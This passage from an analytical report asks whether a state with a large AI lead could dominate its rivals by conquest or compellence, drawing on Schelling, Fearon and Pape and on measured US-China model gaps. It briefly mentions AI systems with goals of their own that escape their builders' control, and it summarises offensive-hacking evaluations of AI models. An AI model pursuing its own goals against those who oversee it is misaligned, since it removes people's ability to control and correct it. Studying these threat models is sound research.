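# Decisive AI advantage between states: domination by conquest or by compellence

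## The argument in five steps

Some writers on AI and international security argue that a state whose AI is far ahead of its rivals' could end competition from them altogether, either by conquest (taking their territory or government by force) or by compellence (using threats to make them do something or stop doing it). Stephen Clare makes this argument in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to work on large global problems. He worries about a totalitarian regime that never falls. Past ones fell, he argues, through some mix of outside enemies, resistance at home and trouble over the succession. Outside enemies were a major cause, as foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Clare writes that a state with significantly more advanced AI than its rivals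 might gain "a decisive technological edge" and dominate the world "through conquest or compellence", which would remove the threat from outside enemies.

Clare thinks permanent totalitarian rule is improbable. For roughly the next century, he multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group tries for it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, and gets about 0.3%. Elsewhere he says only that the risk is below 1%. These figures cover the whole path to stable totalitarianism, not just the chance that AI lets one state dominate the others. The 5% is the chance that a regime both gains a decisive advantage over its rivals and then entrenches itself. So on his numbers, the chance of gaining the advantage alone, given the technology and a leader who tries, is at least 5% and may be much higher. His estimate also excludes cases where a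 democracy comes to dominate its rivals.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Clare cites, estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. Both men stress how much guesswork goes into their numbers, but Caplan's estimate, at least, depends heavily on whether independent rivals survive.

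### From Bostrom to the AI race

Clare's note to the passage points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom was thinking more of an AI system, or the project that builds one, than of a government. A state starts out much bigger. When an online reading group discussed whether the American atomic monopoly after 1945 would have qualified, KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, found it plausible that the United States could have used it to dominate the world, and hard to see how any small group could have. But people run states, so some human hesitation returns when a government gives the orders. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that humans shrink from staking everything they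 have on an even chance of doubling it, and that many of the things that hold humans back would not hold back an artificial system.

Later writers have adapted the definition, usually by adding to it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) narrows it to having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by an opponent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies it to states, as the ability to secure preferred outcomes "across all levers of power", and adds that the state must be able to keep that position indefinitely. Alongside Bostrom's definition, Clare cites a reported remark by Mark Esper, a former US Secretary of Defense, that the first nation to harness AI will have a decisive battlefield advantage for many years. This is a much weaker claim, because a country's army can win battles for a generation without the country ruling any other.

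In this report, the leading state is the one whose AI is markedly more advanced than its rivals', and the target is the state it attacks or threatens. A decisive edge is a technological lead so large that the target cannot prevent its own defeat. A leading state could have a decisive edge over one neighbour and still be far from the world domination Bostrom describes.

The debate also uses some terms from AI research. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go far beyond that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that some people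 use the word for a system that surpasses the brightest humans in every domain, and others for one that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence. A rival would face something very different in the second case. An intelligence explosion is a cycle in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of it.

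People who accept much the same premise about superintelligence have drawn opposite recommendations from it. In Situational Awareness (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over states without it. He concludes that the United States and its democratic allies must get there first, preferably with a lead of about two years. Once their victory is clear, they should offer China and other adversaries non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. This deal is milder than conquest, but it is close to compellence because the adversaries would accept it knowing that "their only option is to come to the table".

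In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei also wants democracies ahead, though with more reservations. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models. He asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses", with perhaps 50 million inhabitants, appears around 2027 (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). If one country's military owned it and nobody else had an equivalent, the result would resemble a war "between humans and mice". He would like a coalition of democracies to become dominant and contain autocracies. Yet he lists democratic governments and AI companies among the actors he fears, and he would ban governments from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda.

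Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors among the Aztecs and say it would hold a "strategic monopoly". They consider any state's bid for that monopoly dangerous and expect rivals to respond by sabotaging the project. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark rejects the plan for democracies to lead in AI as flawed regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical views, and as contrary to American security interests. Rendall and colleagues object that racing could end in defeat, start a war, or leave nobody in control of the AI.

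### The steps

Taken apart, the claim that an AI lead would let one state dominate the rest has five steps.

1. One state gains an AI lead over its rivals that is both wide and lasting.
2. The lead becomes military superiority.
3. The leading state disables its rivals' nuclear forces, or wins without ever triggering their use.
4. Superiority produces control over other states, by conquest or by compellence.
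5. The rivals cannot recover.

The usual argument that a state could gain a wide and lasting lead depends on automated research. Amadori and colleagues describe it as part of what they call the dominance doctrine. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, the best systems improve fastest, and even a small gap keeps growing. Situational Awareness argues that a lead of one to three years could be as great an advantage as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

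Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the 2026 paper on the AI race with a third author, had already questioned this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that progress may be continuous enough that no single advance in capability is decisive, and that rivals may steal technology they cannot build. Aschenbrenner shares the worry about theft. In 2024 he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the trained models unless the laboratories improved it.

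The leading state must then turn its lead into military superiority before the lead runs out. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers developing a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade, while robot factories make billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. Manufacturing is the slow part, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that robotics is advancing quickly enough to make the weapons in time, at least in the short term. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the leader would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if AI spreads through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Aschenbrenner's partial answer is that superhuman hacking might shut down an opposing military before the leading state has built much. The shorter the lead, the more the argument depends on weapons like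 this, which need little manufacturing.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both address the obvious objection that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that superintelligence would allow a disarming first strike, one that destroys or disables a rival's nuclear forces before they can fire. Amodei says only that he is not "totally sure" the deterrent would hold. He also raises the possibility that a state could take over another with AI surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving the target no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Rendall and colleagues cite an opposing view from the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

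A game-theory paper shows how much rides on this step. In the ordinary nuclear standoff that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes, a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V. Failure brings the destruction D of a nuclear war, and the attacker pays a cost I either way. Striking breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, that is, when V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

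Without the term I, a strike with a 90% chance of success breaks even when the prize is one-ninth the size of D, while one with a 10% chance needs a prize nine times D. The paper removes this reason for caution in the race to AGI by assuming that the winner, provided its AI obeys it, dominates everyone absolutely and faces no second strike, meaning no nuclear retaliation from a rival that has absorbed an attack. It follows that waiting provides no safety. But this conclusion depends on the assumption, and a reader who thinks that some submarines would survive would assign a low π, which restores the reason for caution.

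Control is the least argued of the five steps. Amadori and colleagues describe a leading state that stops every other AI programme "through threat or actual military engagement", as though the two were interchangeable. Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours suggests that threats alone may be enough to make rivals adopt certain policies or hand over critical systems, but offers no mechanism beyond the strength of the threat. *Superintelligence* had less need of a mechanism because it defines the advantage as sufficient for domination. Between governments, the mechanism needs explaining, because a state able to defeat another may still be unable to make its leaders obey. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists as research questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like and whether destroying nuclear and AI arsenals would be sufficient.

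Clare pictures a dominant state that prevents recovery by monitoring the technological progress of potential rivals and crushing any that begin to build power. Bostrom calls the end state a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is harder to classify. If the defeated side keeps its government and autonomy, the dominance can be permanent only if someone keeps enforcing the non-proliferation regime.

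All five steps also assume that the leading state controls its own AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that advanced systems will probably have goals of their own, in which case building a national advantage on them may be a mistake from the start.

### When a step fails

The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its five steps. As an illustration, if each step had an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole would have about a 33% chance, and at 50% each it would have about 3%. But the steps are correlated, because a lead wide enough to make new weapons easy to develop would also make it easier to find submarines and to keep rivals down afterwards. Estimating the five chances in isolation and multiplying them will therefore probably give too low a figure.

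Dominance also comes in degrees, so the leading state could gain some of it even if one step of the argument fails. If nuclear retaliation remains a real threat, that state has strong reason to leave nuclear-armed rivals' homelands alone, but it could still gain regional control by defeating or intimidating neighbours that have no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to risk a nuclear war for them. If instead the lead lasts only five years, that may be long enough to settle a border or dictate a treaty, and such settlements can outlast the lead.

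A lead in AI could benefit a state even if it never produces military superiority. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers AI systems that replace human workers and give their developer a large economic advantage, which it might convert into stable control. Even without such control, a much richer state can expect better bargaining terms. If a state does gain military superiority but not control, it may still be able to destroy other states without being able to rule them. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, since it may require being safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

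Partial dominance has many precedents. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, the British Empire at its peak held about a quarter of the world's land and people, and the Mongols held about a fifth of the land and 30% of the people. An AI-equipped autocracy might not need a lead over other states. Amodei describes a world of rival autocratic blocs, none able to overpower the others but each able to repress its own population. Clare describes a similar case in which a government in one large country copies, buys or steals AI invented elsewhere and uses it to entrench itself at home. He suspects that capturing a single powerful country this way, without world conquest, may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

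## Conquest and compellence told apart

Writers on AI dominance often mention conquest and compellence together, as Clare does in his 80,000 Hours profile. A leading state might achieve either without the other, because they require different things of the target.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes taking what you want by brute force from making someone give it to you by coercion. Brute force depends on how strong each side is. An army that can occupy a province or sink a fleet needs nothing from the enemy's government. Coercion depends on what the enemy wants to avoid. On Schelling's account, burning a village gains the attacker nothing directly and helps only if people change their behaviour to prevent further attacks.

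A coercer therefore has to learn what its target values, and make clear which behaviour will bring on the harm and which will prevent it. The target must believe that complying will spare it, since a state that expects destruction either way has no reason to give in. For the same reason, complying must leave the target better off than suffering the harm would.

Schelling writes that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". A policeman can knock a man out without his cooperation, but to make him walk to jail, the policeman needs a painful hold that eases as long as the man keeps walking. Suppose a leading state wants a rival to stop developing advanced AI. It can bomb the data centres without the rival's cooperation. This is brute force, but it isn't conquest if the bombers then fly home. If the leading state also wants a list of hidden laboratories and free access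 for inspectors, the rival's own officials have to provide them. Obtaining the critical systems that Clare imagines rivals handing over would mostly require cooperation too, although a leading state with good enough hackers might take some of them without it.

The same kind of killing can serve conquest or compellence. Schelling describes hunting down Comanches to exterminate them as brute force, and raiding their villages to make the survivors behave as coercion. Whether violence coerces also depends on whom it reaches. German bombs in 1940 might have frightened Londoners into fleeing, but Churchill's government would not have yielded over a few casualties, and the raids affected it mainly by slowing production.

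Schelling expected coercion to be most conspicuous between unequal countries. If nobody doubts how a fight would end, the stronger state can go straight to bargaining, as Hitler did with Austria. Between rough equals in the century before 1945, an army usually had to beat the opposing army before it could do decisive harm to the people behind it. With nuclear weapons, a state can now do monstrous harm without first defeating the opposing army.

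Soldiers have never much liked this vocabulary, even though *Arms and Influence* is standard reading on the subject. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that "coercion" reminds officers of blackmail and that they like "brute force" no better. They readily accept deterrence, but may resist the idea that their job involves threatening people.

### Compellence and deterrence

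Schelling uses "coercion" for two kinds of threat. Deterrence aims to keep a target from starting something, and compellence aims to make it do something or stop doing something. Some later writers, including Robert Pape, use "coercion" only for compellence, so claims about how often coercion works are not always about the same thing. Schelling coined "compellence" in "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, because he could find no better English word. He gives several reasons why compellence is harder than deterrence.

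A state that deters can lay a minefield and wait, since the next move is up to the enemy. A state that compels usually has to act first, often by starting a harm that continues until the target complies, and it must be able to tolerate the effects on itself until the pressure works. It also has to set a deadline, because otherwise the target can put off complying forever, but the deadline must leave enough time to comply. Finally, it has to say how much it wants. "Stop where you are" is clear enough, but "go back" leaves the target unsure how far to go and whether another demand will follow.

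Giving way to compellence is also more humiliating than being deterred, because everyone can see it. A deterred government can claim that it never meant to attack. The Soviet Union always said that its intentions towards Western Europe were peaceful, and nobody could prove that NATO had deterred it from attacking. But when it withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962, it could hardly claim that it had been planning to do so anyway.

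The Cuban missile crisis shows how a state making a compellent threat can make its task easier by leaving the next move to its opponent. American warnings had failed to deter the Soviet Union from installing the missiles, so President Kennedy had to get them removed. He blockaded Cuba. The blockade could not itself remove the missiles, but once the warships were in place they could wait, and the Soviet government had to decide whether its freighters would turn back or risk a collision. Schelling counts this as a compellent threat with some of the advantages of a deterrent one, and thinks Kennedy was lucky to find it.

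On these definitions, demanding that a rival never start a superintelligence project would be deterrence, while demanding that it close an existing one would be compellence. The second demand would be a hard case of compellence because the rival would have to publicly dismiss or reassign its researchers by a deadline someone else had set.

### Punishment, denial and the fait accompli

Threats also differ in whether they rely on punishment or denial. Punishment hurts civilians or the economy until the target would lose more by holding out than by conceding. Denial persuades the target that it cannot get what it is fighting for, however much it is willing to suffer. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) studied when air attack makes a government concede, and argued that the key to success was to attack the enemy's military strategy rather than its economy, people or leaders.

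Looking back in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape counts 40 cases from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. He says that success usually came from denial, and that punishment rarely if ever worked. His best example is Vietnam. Between 1965 and 1968, American bombers tried to make North Vietnam end its insurgency in the South, and failed. In 1972 a very similar campaign brought the North to the negotiating table and halted its operations against the South for several years, although it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage than the earlier one. By 1972 North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla warfare, which bombing could do little to disrupt, to a large conventional invasion, which air power and the South Vietnamese army could stop.

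Pape is here defending his own theory, and some of the cases need a judgement about what a government was thinking. He grants that Serbia's surrender of Kosovo in 1999 may be an exception, where punishment had some effect, but thinks that Slobodan Milosevic more probably feared a ground invasion. As War on the Rocks recounts, critics often found his categories too mechanistic. (He has two more: risk, a close relative of punishment, and decapitation, which attacks the leadership.)

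Denial is also expensive. By Pape's own account, even a successful coercer usually saves little time or expense compared with fighting the war to its end. *Air Power Meets Clausewitz* (Mendes 2019) questions whether military coercion is fundamentally different from war. That doubt is strongest for denial, since wrecking an army until its government concedes looks very much like winning a war. The remaining difference is that the government concedes while it still has something to save. A leading state with a decisive edge might get that concession with less time and expense than the bombing campaigns Pape studied, if it could show the target that defeat was certain without first having to inflict it. Pape's cases don't show whether a target would believe such a demonstration.

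A state can also seize something and leave the owner to decide whether to fight for it, which the political scientist Dan Altman calls a fait accompli. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* (2018), he counted 112 land grabs of this kind between 1918 and 2016 and found that states overwhelmingly preferred them to coercion for gaining territory. Altman's *Taking Territory* (2026) uses data on 175 cases. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Large conquests have since become rarer, but states have continued to seize small areas and then try to avoid a war over them.

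The fait accompli does not fit neatly into either of Schelling's categories. The seizure is brute force and needs no consent. Afterwards the seizing state has the deterrer's advantage, because it can do nothing while the owner has to choose between starting a war and accepting the loss. But Altman counts seizures of land, and a leading state that wanted a rival to change its policy or open its laboratories would have nothing to seize by surprise.

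### Four hard cases

Most real episodes combine conquest and compellence. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what the target's government could still decide and what would have happened if it had refused to comply.

In March 1939 Germany compelled the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to give up a defence, and then conquered the Czech lands almost without fighting. Hácha, who led what the Munich agreement had left of the country, went to Berlin, where Hitler told him that German troops would march in that morning and Göring threatened to bomb Prague. He signed away his country's independence before dawn. The takeover was still a conquest, because the invasion would have gone ahead without his signature, and some German units had already crossed the border. Hácha could only decide whether Czech soldiers would resist.

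Germany entered Denmark by brute force in 1940 and then coerced its government into surrendering. A speaker in the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* gives Denmark as the classic example of coercion, because Hitler's army entered it unopposed, and Poland as the classic example of brute force. But when the German envoy delivered his demands on 9 April, German troops were already crossing the border and landing in Copenhagen, and some Danish soldiers fought. The government gave in within hours, with bombers overhead. Schelling is right that violence made the Danes submit even though Germany withheld most of it. Denmark's own government continued to run much of the country until August 1943.

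Japan's surrender in August 1945 combines punishment with denial, and historians still argue over which mattered more. Schelling reads the atomic bombs as punishment, aimed at "the survivors in Tokyo" rather than at Hiroshima's factories. Ward Wilson's *The Winning Weapon?* (2007) argues that denial was decisive. Japan's leaders had two plans for ending the war, and in his account both could still have worked after Hiroshima, but the Soviet invasion ruined them. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* also gives the invasion more weight, while the historians Asada Sadao and Richard Frank give more to Hiroshima. Critics of the bombing, as FPRI's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) describes, go further and hold that Japan's leaders were already seeking to surrender and that Washington knew it. If so, the bombs compelled little that was not coming anyway. The surrender led to a foreign occupation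 that began with an order from Japan's own emperor to stop fighting.

Whether Crimea counts as conquest or compellence depends on whose decision one considers. Russian soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases in February 2014, and Russia annexed the peninsula in March. The government in Kyiv faced a fait accompli and had to choose between losing Crimea and starting a war with a much stronger, nuclear-armed neighbour. The garrisons faced compellence, because armed men at the gate told them to surrender or leave. Russian forces elsewhere on Ukraine's border added a deterrent threat against any attempt to retake the peninsula.

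### What an edge does to the bargain

If a threat can win what a war would win, a state with a large advantage seems to have no need to fight. The standard reasoning comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose the leading state and its target dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, the leading state wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting also inflicts losses of a on the leading state and b on the target, measured in the same units as the prize. War is therefore worth 100p − a to the leading state and 100(1 − p) − b to the target. Both would prefer any settlement that gives the leading state more than 100p − a and less than 100p + b to a war.

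With even odds and costs of 10 each, war is worth 40 to either side, so both do better with any division that gives the leading state between 40 and 60. (In Fearon's example war costs each side 20, which widens the range to 30 to 70. The more a war would waste, the more room there is for a deal.) Now suppose an AI edge raises the leading state's odds to 90% and cuts its cost to 2, while the target's cost stays at 10. The range moves to 88 to 100. The target would get nothing, on average, from fighting, so it should accept almost any settlement that leaves it something. A state with a known edge should therefore win by threat what it would win by war, without the damage.

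| Situation | Odds for leading state | Cost of war: leading state / target | Value of war: leading state / target | Leading state's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 50% | 10 / 10 | 40 / 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Even odds, harsher punishment | 50% | 10 / 40 | 40 / 10 | 40 to 90 |
| Large edge | 90% | 2 / 10 | 88 / 0 | 88 to 100 |
| Large edge, very determined target | 90% | 2 / 2 | 88 / 8 | 88 to 92 |

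The other two rows give further examples. Punishment without better odds raises what the target would give up to avoid a war from 60 to 90, but what the leading state can expect from fighting stays at 40. If that state already holds half the prize, a war would leave it worse off, and a target that realizes this may refuse to concede. Better odds make the threat to fight believable as well as frightening. This is at least consistent with Pape's finding that denial works more often than punishment, though he explains it by how governments behave in a serious dispute rather than by a calculation like this one.

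The last row depends on Fearon's measuring the costs of war relative to what each side has at stake, so the same casualties count for less when a state cares more about winning. For a people fighting for its survival as a nation, its cost b may be very small, which would lower the upper end of the range for a deal.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational governments might still go to war. One is private information. Suppose the leading state has a 90% chance of winning, but the target, which has not seen its new weapons, estimates 60%. The target will concede at most 70 and the leading state wants at least 88, so they cannot reach a deal. The leading state can say that it is stronger, but the target has good reason to discount the claim, because the leading state would say the same if it were bluffing. Showing the weapons might convince the target, though a cyberattack tool becomes much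 less useful once the other side's engineers have studied it.

Another is that states cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. The calculation above assumes they divide the prize only once, but a real target that hands over 90 today must worry that the leading state will come back for the other 10. Fearon traces preventive war to the same problem. He argues that a rival's expected growth is not enough to explain an attack, since the two states could still strike a deal if the rising one could bind itself not to exploit its future strength.

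The prize may also be hard to divide. Before the Franco-Prussian War the immediate quarrel was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and nobody seems to have proposed that the candidates share it. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the other two, because states can usually pay each other in money or link one issue to another. They could even draw lots. In the large-edge case, a lottery giving the leading state a 94% chance of the whole prize would be worth 94 to it and 6 to the target, and both would prefer that to war. But the loser could still refuse to hand over the prize, which brings back the problem of promises. Powell (2006) concludes more generally that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem and do not explain war separately.

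The argument so far treats each state as one decision-maker, as Fearon does deliberately. He sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Schelling had already argued that coercing a government may require a change in who holds power inside it. Hitler could not be coerced because he had nothing to save by yielding, and the plot against him by some of his generals, who could be coerced, failed. Japan's surrender owed as much to shifts of authority within its government as to ministers changing their minds. The few people who would lose their posts or their lives by accepting a leading state's terms may therefore reject them, even if the terms would suit their country very well.

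### What each route leaves behind

Conquest requires enough force to defeat the target's armed forces and enough people or machines to govern its territory afterwards. It can succeed even against a government that would rather die than agree to any terms. Once the leading state, or someone it appoints, runs the police and the courts, the old government can no longer organise a recovery. But the leading state then has to police a whole population, and the war may have destroyed some of what it wanted, for example by wrecking chip factories or killing the engineers who know how to run them.

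Compellence takes much less manpower than conquest, but it requires a target government intact enough to carry out the leading state's orders. If the leading state destroys the ministries and the communications network in the opening hours, there may be nobody left to surrender. When the threat succeeds, the target government stays in office, keeps its tax revenue and scientists, and still has a grievance, so the leading state has to make sure it honors its promise.

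Some promises are easy to check. Satellite images can show whether an army has left an island, for example. But a government that agrees to stop AI research must keep complying year after year, while the people who know how to do the research remain in the country. Schelling expected such lasting compliance to require a pledge, a hostage, or a threat that the stronger side could repeat. When British aircraft bombed the villages of rebellious Arab tribes between the world wars, the terms for ending the raids included a fine and human hostages, apparently in part so that the British could enforce the terms later without more bombing.

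A fait accompli works only if the seized territory is small enough that its owner would rather lose it than fight. The owner's government stays in power everywhere else, and the state that seized the territory has a new border to guard.

The difference between conquest and compellence affects how permanent dominance could be. Caplan's estimate of the risk from world totalitarianism depends heavily on how many independent countries remain. Conquest reduces that number, while compellence leaves it at least formally unchanged. Whether the surviving governments still count as independent depends on how closely the leading state can watch them.

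Conquest and compellence can also work together. Schelling retells a story from Xenophon about a commander who burned down some villages and then sent prisoners into the hills to warn the remaining tribes that their villages would be next unless they came down and submitted. He sees the same principle in 1956, when the Soviet Union crushed Budapest and cowed Poland and its other neighbours. A leading state that wanted obedience from twenty countries might only need to conquer a weak one and then negotiate with the rest.

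## How large an AI lead is and how long it lasts

The argument's first step requires a lead that is both large and lasting. At present, the leading state would be the United States, and its closest rival would be China. Estimates of how far China's best models lag behind American ones range from about three to nine months, partly because the estimates measure different things.

### The measured gap

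Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American developers built every model at the frontier of this index. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own benchmarks in April 2026 and put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said the United States led by six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

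Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at 4.4 months. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described its own report as partly advocacy, but the report used data from METR, an independent nonprofit. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks take people.

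On any given test, China's released models should trail America's by no more than open models trail closed ones, because the best open models are Chinese and China's best model must be at least as good as its best open one. The two gaps are not the same, since American companies also publish open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. At the end of 2025, however, including China's closed models made almost no difference. Epoch AI scored Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max at 145.3 and Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2 Thinking at 145.1.

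Converting score gaps into months is less exact than these figures suggest. Epoch's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, but Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that models arrive in jumps and rarely have identical scores, so the measured lag depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which puts it five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, but more than eight months behind GPT-5, which scored 150.0. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to the Chinese and US scores and compare those.

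Some of the most striking headlines measure the lead in test scores rather than time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The 3% figure comes from LiveBench, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. When the best models already get most of a test right, a small difference in score can hide a large difference in ability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 65 points to 47 in late November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence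 Index, which had recently changed its mix of tests.

Developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many labs buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is probably narrower than its American competitors.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models only on hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and on long attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the long attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has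 fewer such tests. The lag through most of 2025 had been six to ten months.

The gap between open and closed models may since have widened again. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps yet from two closed models, and warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat them. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would be around the start of the year, before the April jumps. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, the strongest open model on these tasks, was still far behind the leading American models when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it.

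| Source | What it compares | Ability tested | Period or model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | General | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | One Chinese model and the frontier | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | General | Since January 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models | Length of task | Data to September 2026 | 4.4 |
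| AISI | Open and closed models | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Open and closed models | Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Rankings can change much faster than these averages. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Since 2023, though, the time lag has neither disappeared nor grown steadily. All these measurements exclude unreleased models. A government preparing to dominate its rivals might keep its best system secret, and its real lead would then be larger than public tests show.

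### From months to multiples

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If a capability doubles every d months, a rival that is L months behind trails by a factor of

2^(L/d).

The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If we round the doubling time to 4 months, a 4-month lead means the leader's AI can complete tasks 2 times as long as its rival's, a 7-month lead means 3.4 times as long, and a one-year lead means 8 times as long.

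Nobody knows how to convert the length of the tasks an AI can complete into military power. An AI that can do a sixteen-hour programming job when its rival's can do an eight-hour one does not double its owner's military power. A modest lead could still matter a great deal if a valuable ability appears suddenly. For example, fully breaking into one of AISI's simulated networks takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after step 11, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, one of the closed models behind the April jumps, completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, so these results do not show what either model could do to a real military.

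The lead becomes much larger if the leading state speeds up. Suppose it has a twofold lead and its doubling time falls from four months to one, while its rival's stays at four. In six months the leading state's capability doubles six times and the rival's one and a half times. The lead grows by a factor of 2^4.5, from twofold to about 45-fold.

This example keeps the rival at its old pace for all six months, even though it began only four months behind. If better AI made the leading state faster, the rival should get the same boost once its own AI reaches the level at which the leading state sped up. That would take four months, during which the leading state would double four times and the rival once, so the lead would grow from twofold to 16-fold and stay there.

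| Lag | Lead while both double every 4 months | Lead once both double every month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2-fold | 16-fold |
| 7 months | 3.4-fold | 128-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 4,096-fold |

In each row of the table, the rival's lag in months stays the same. Faster progress widens the gap in capability, but the leading state would still have only four, seven or twelve months before its rival reached its current level. The lead can last longer only if something keeps the rival from speeding up too.

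### Would automated research widen the lead?

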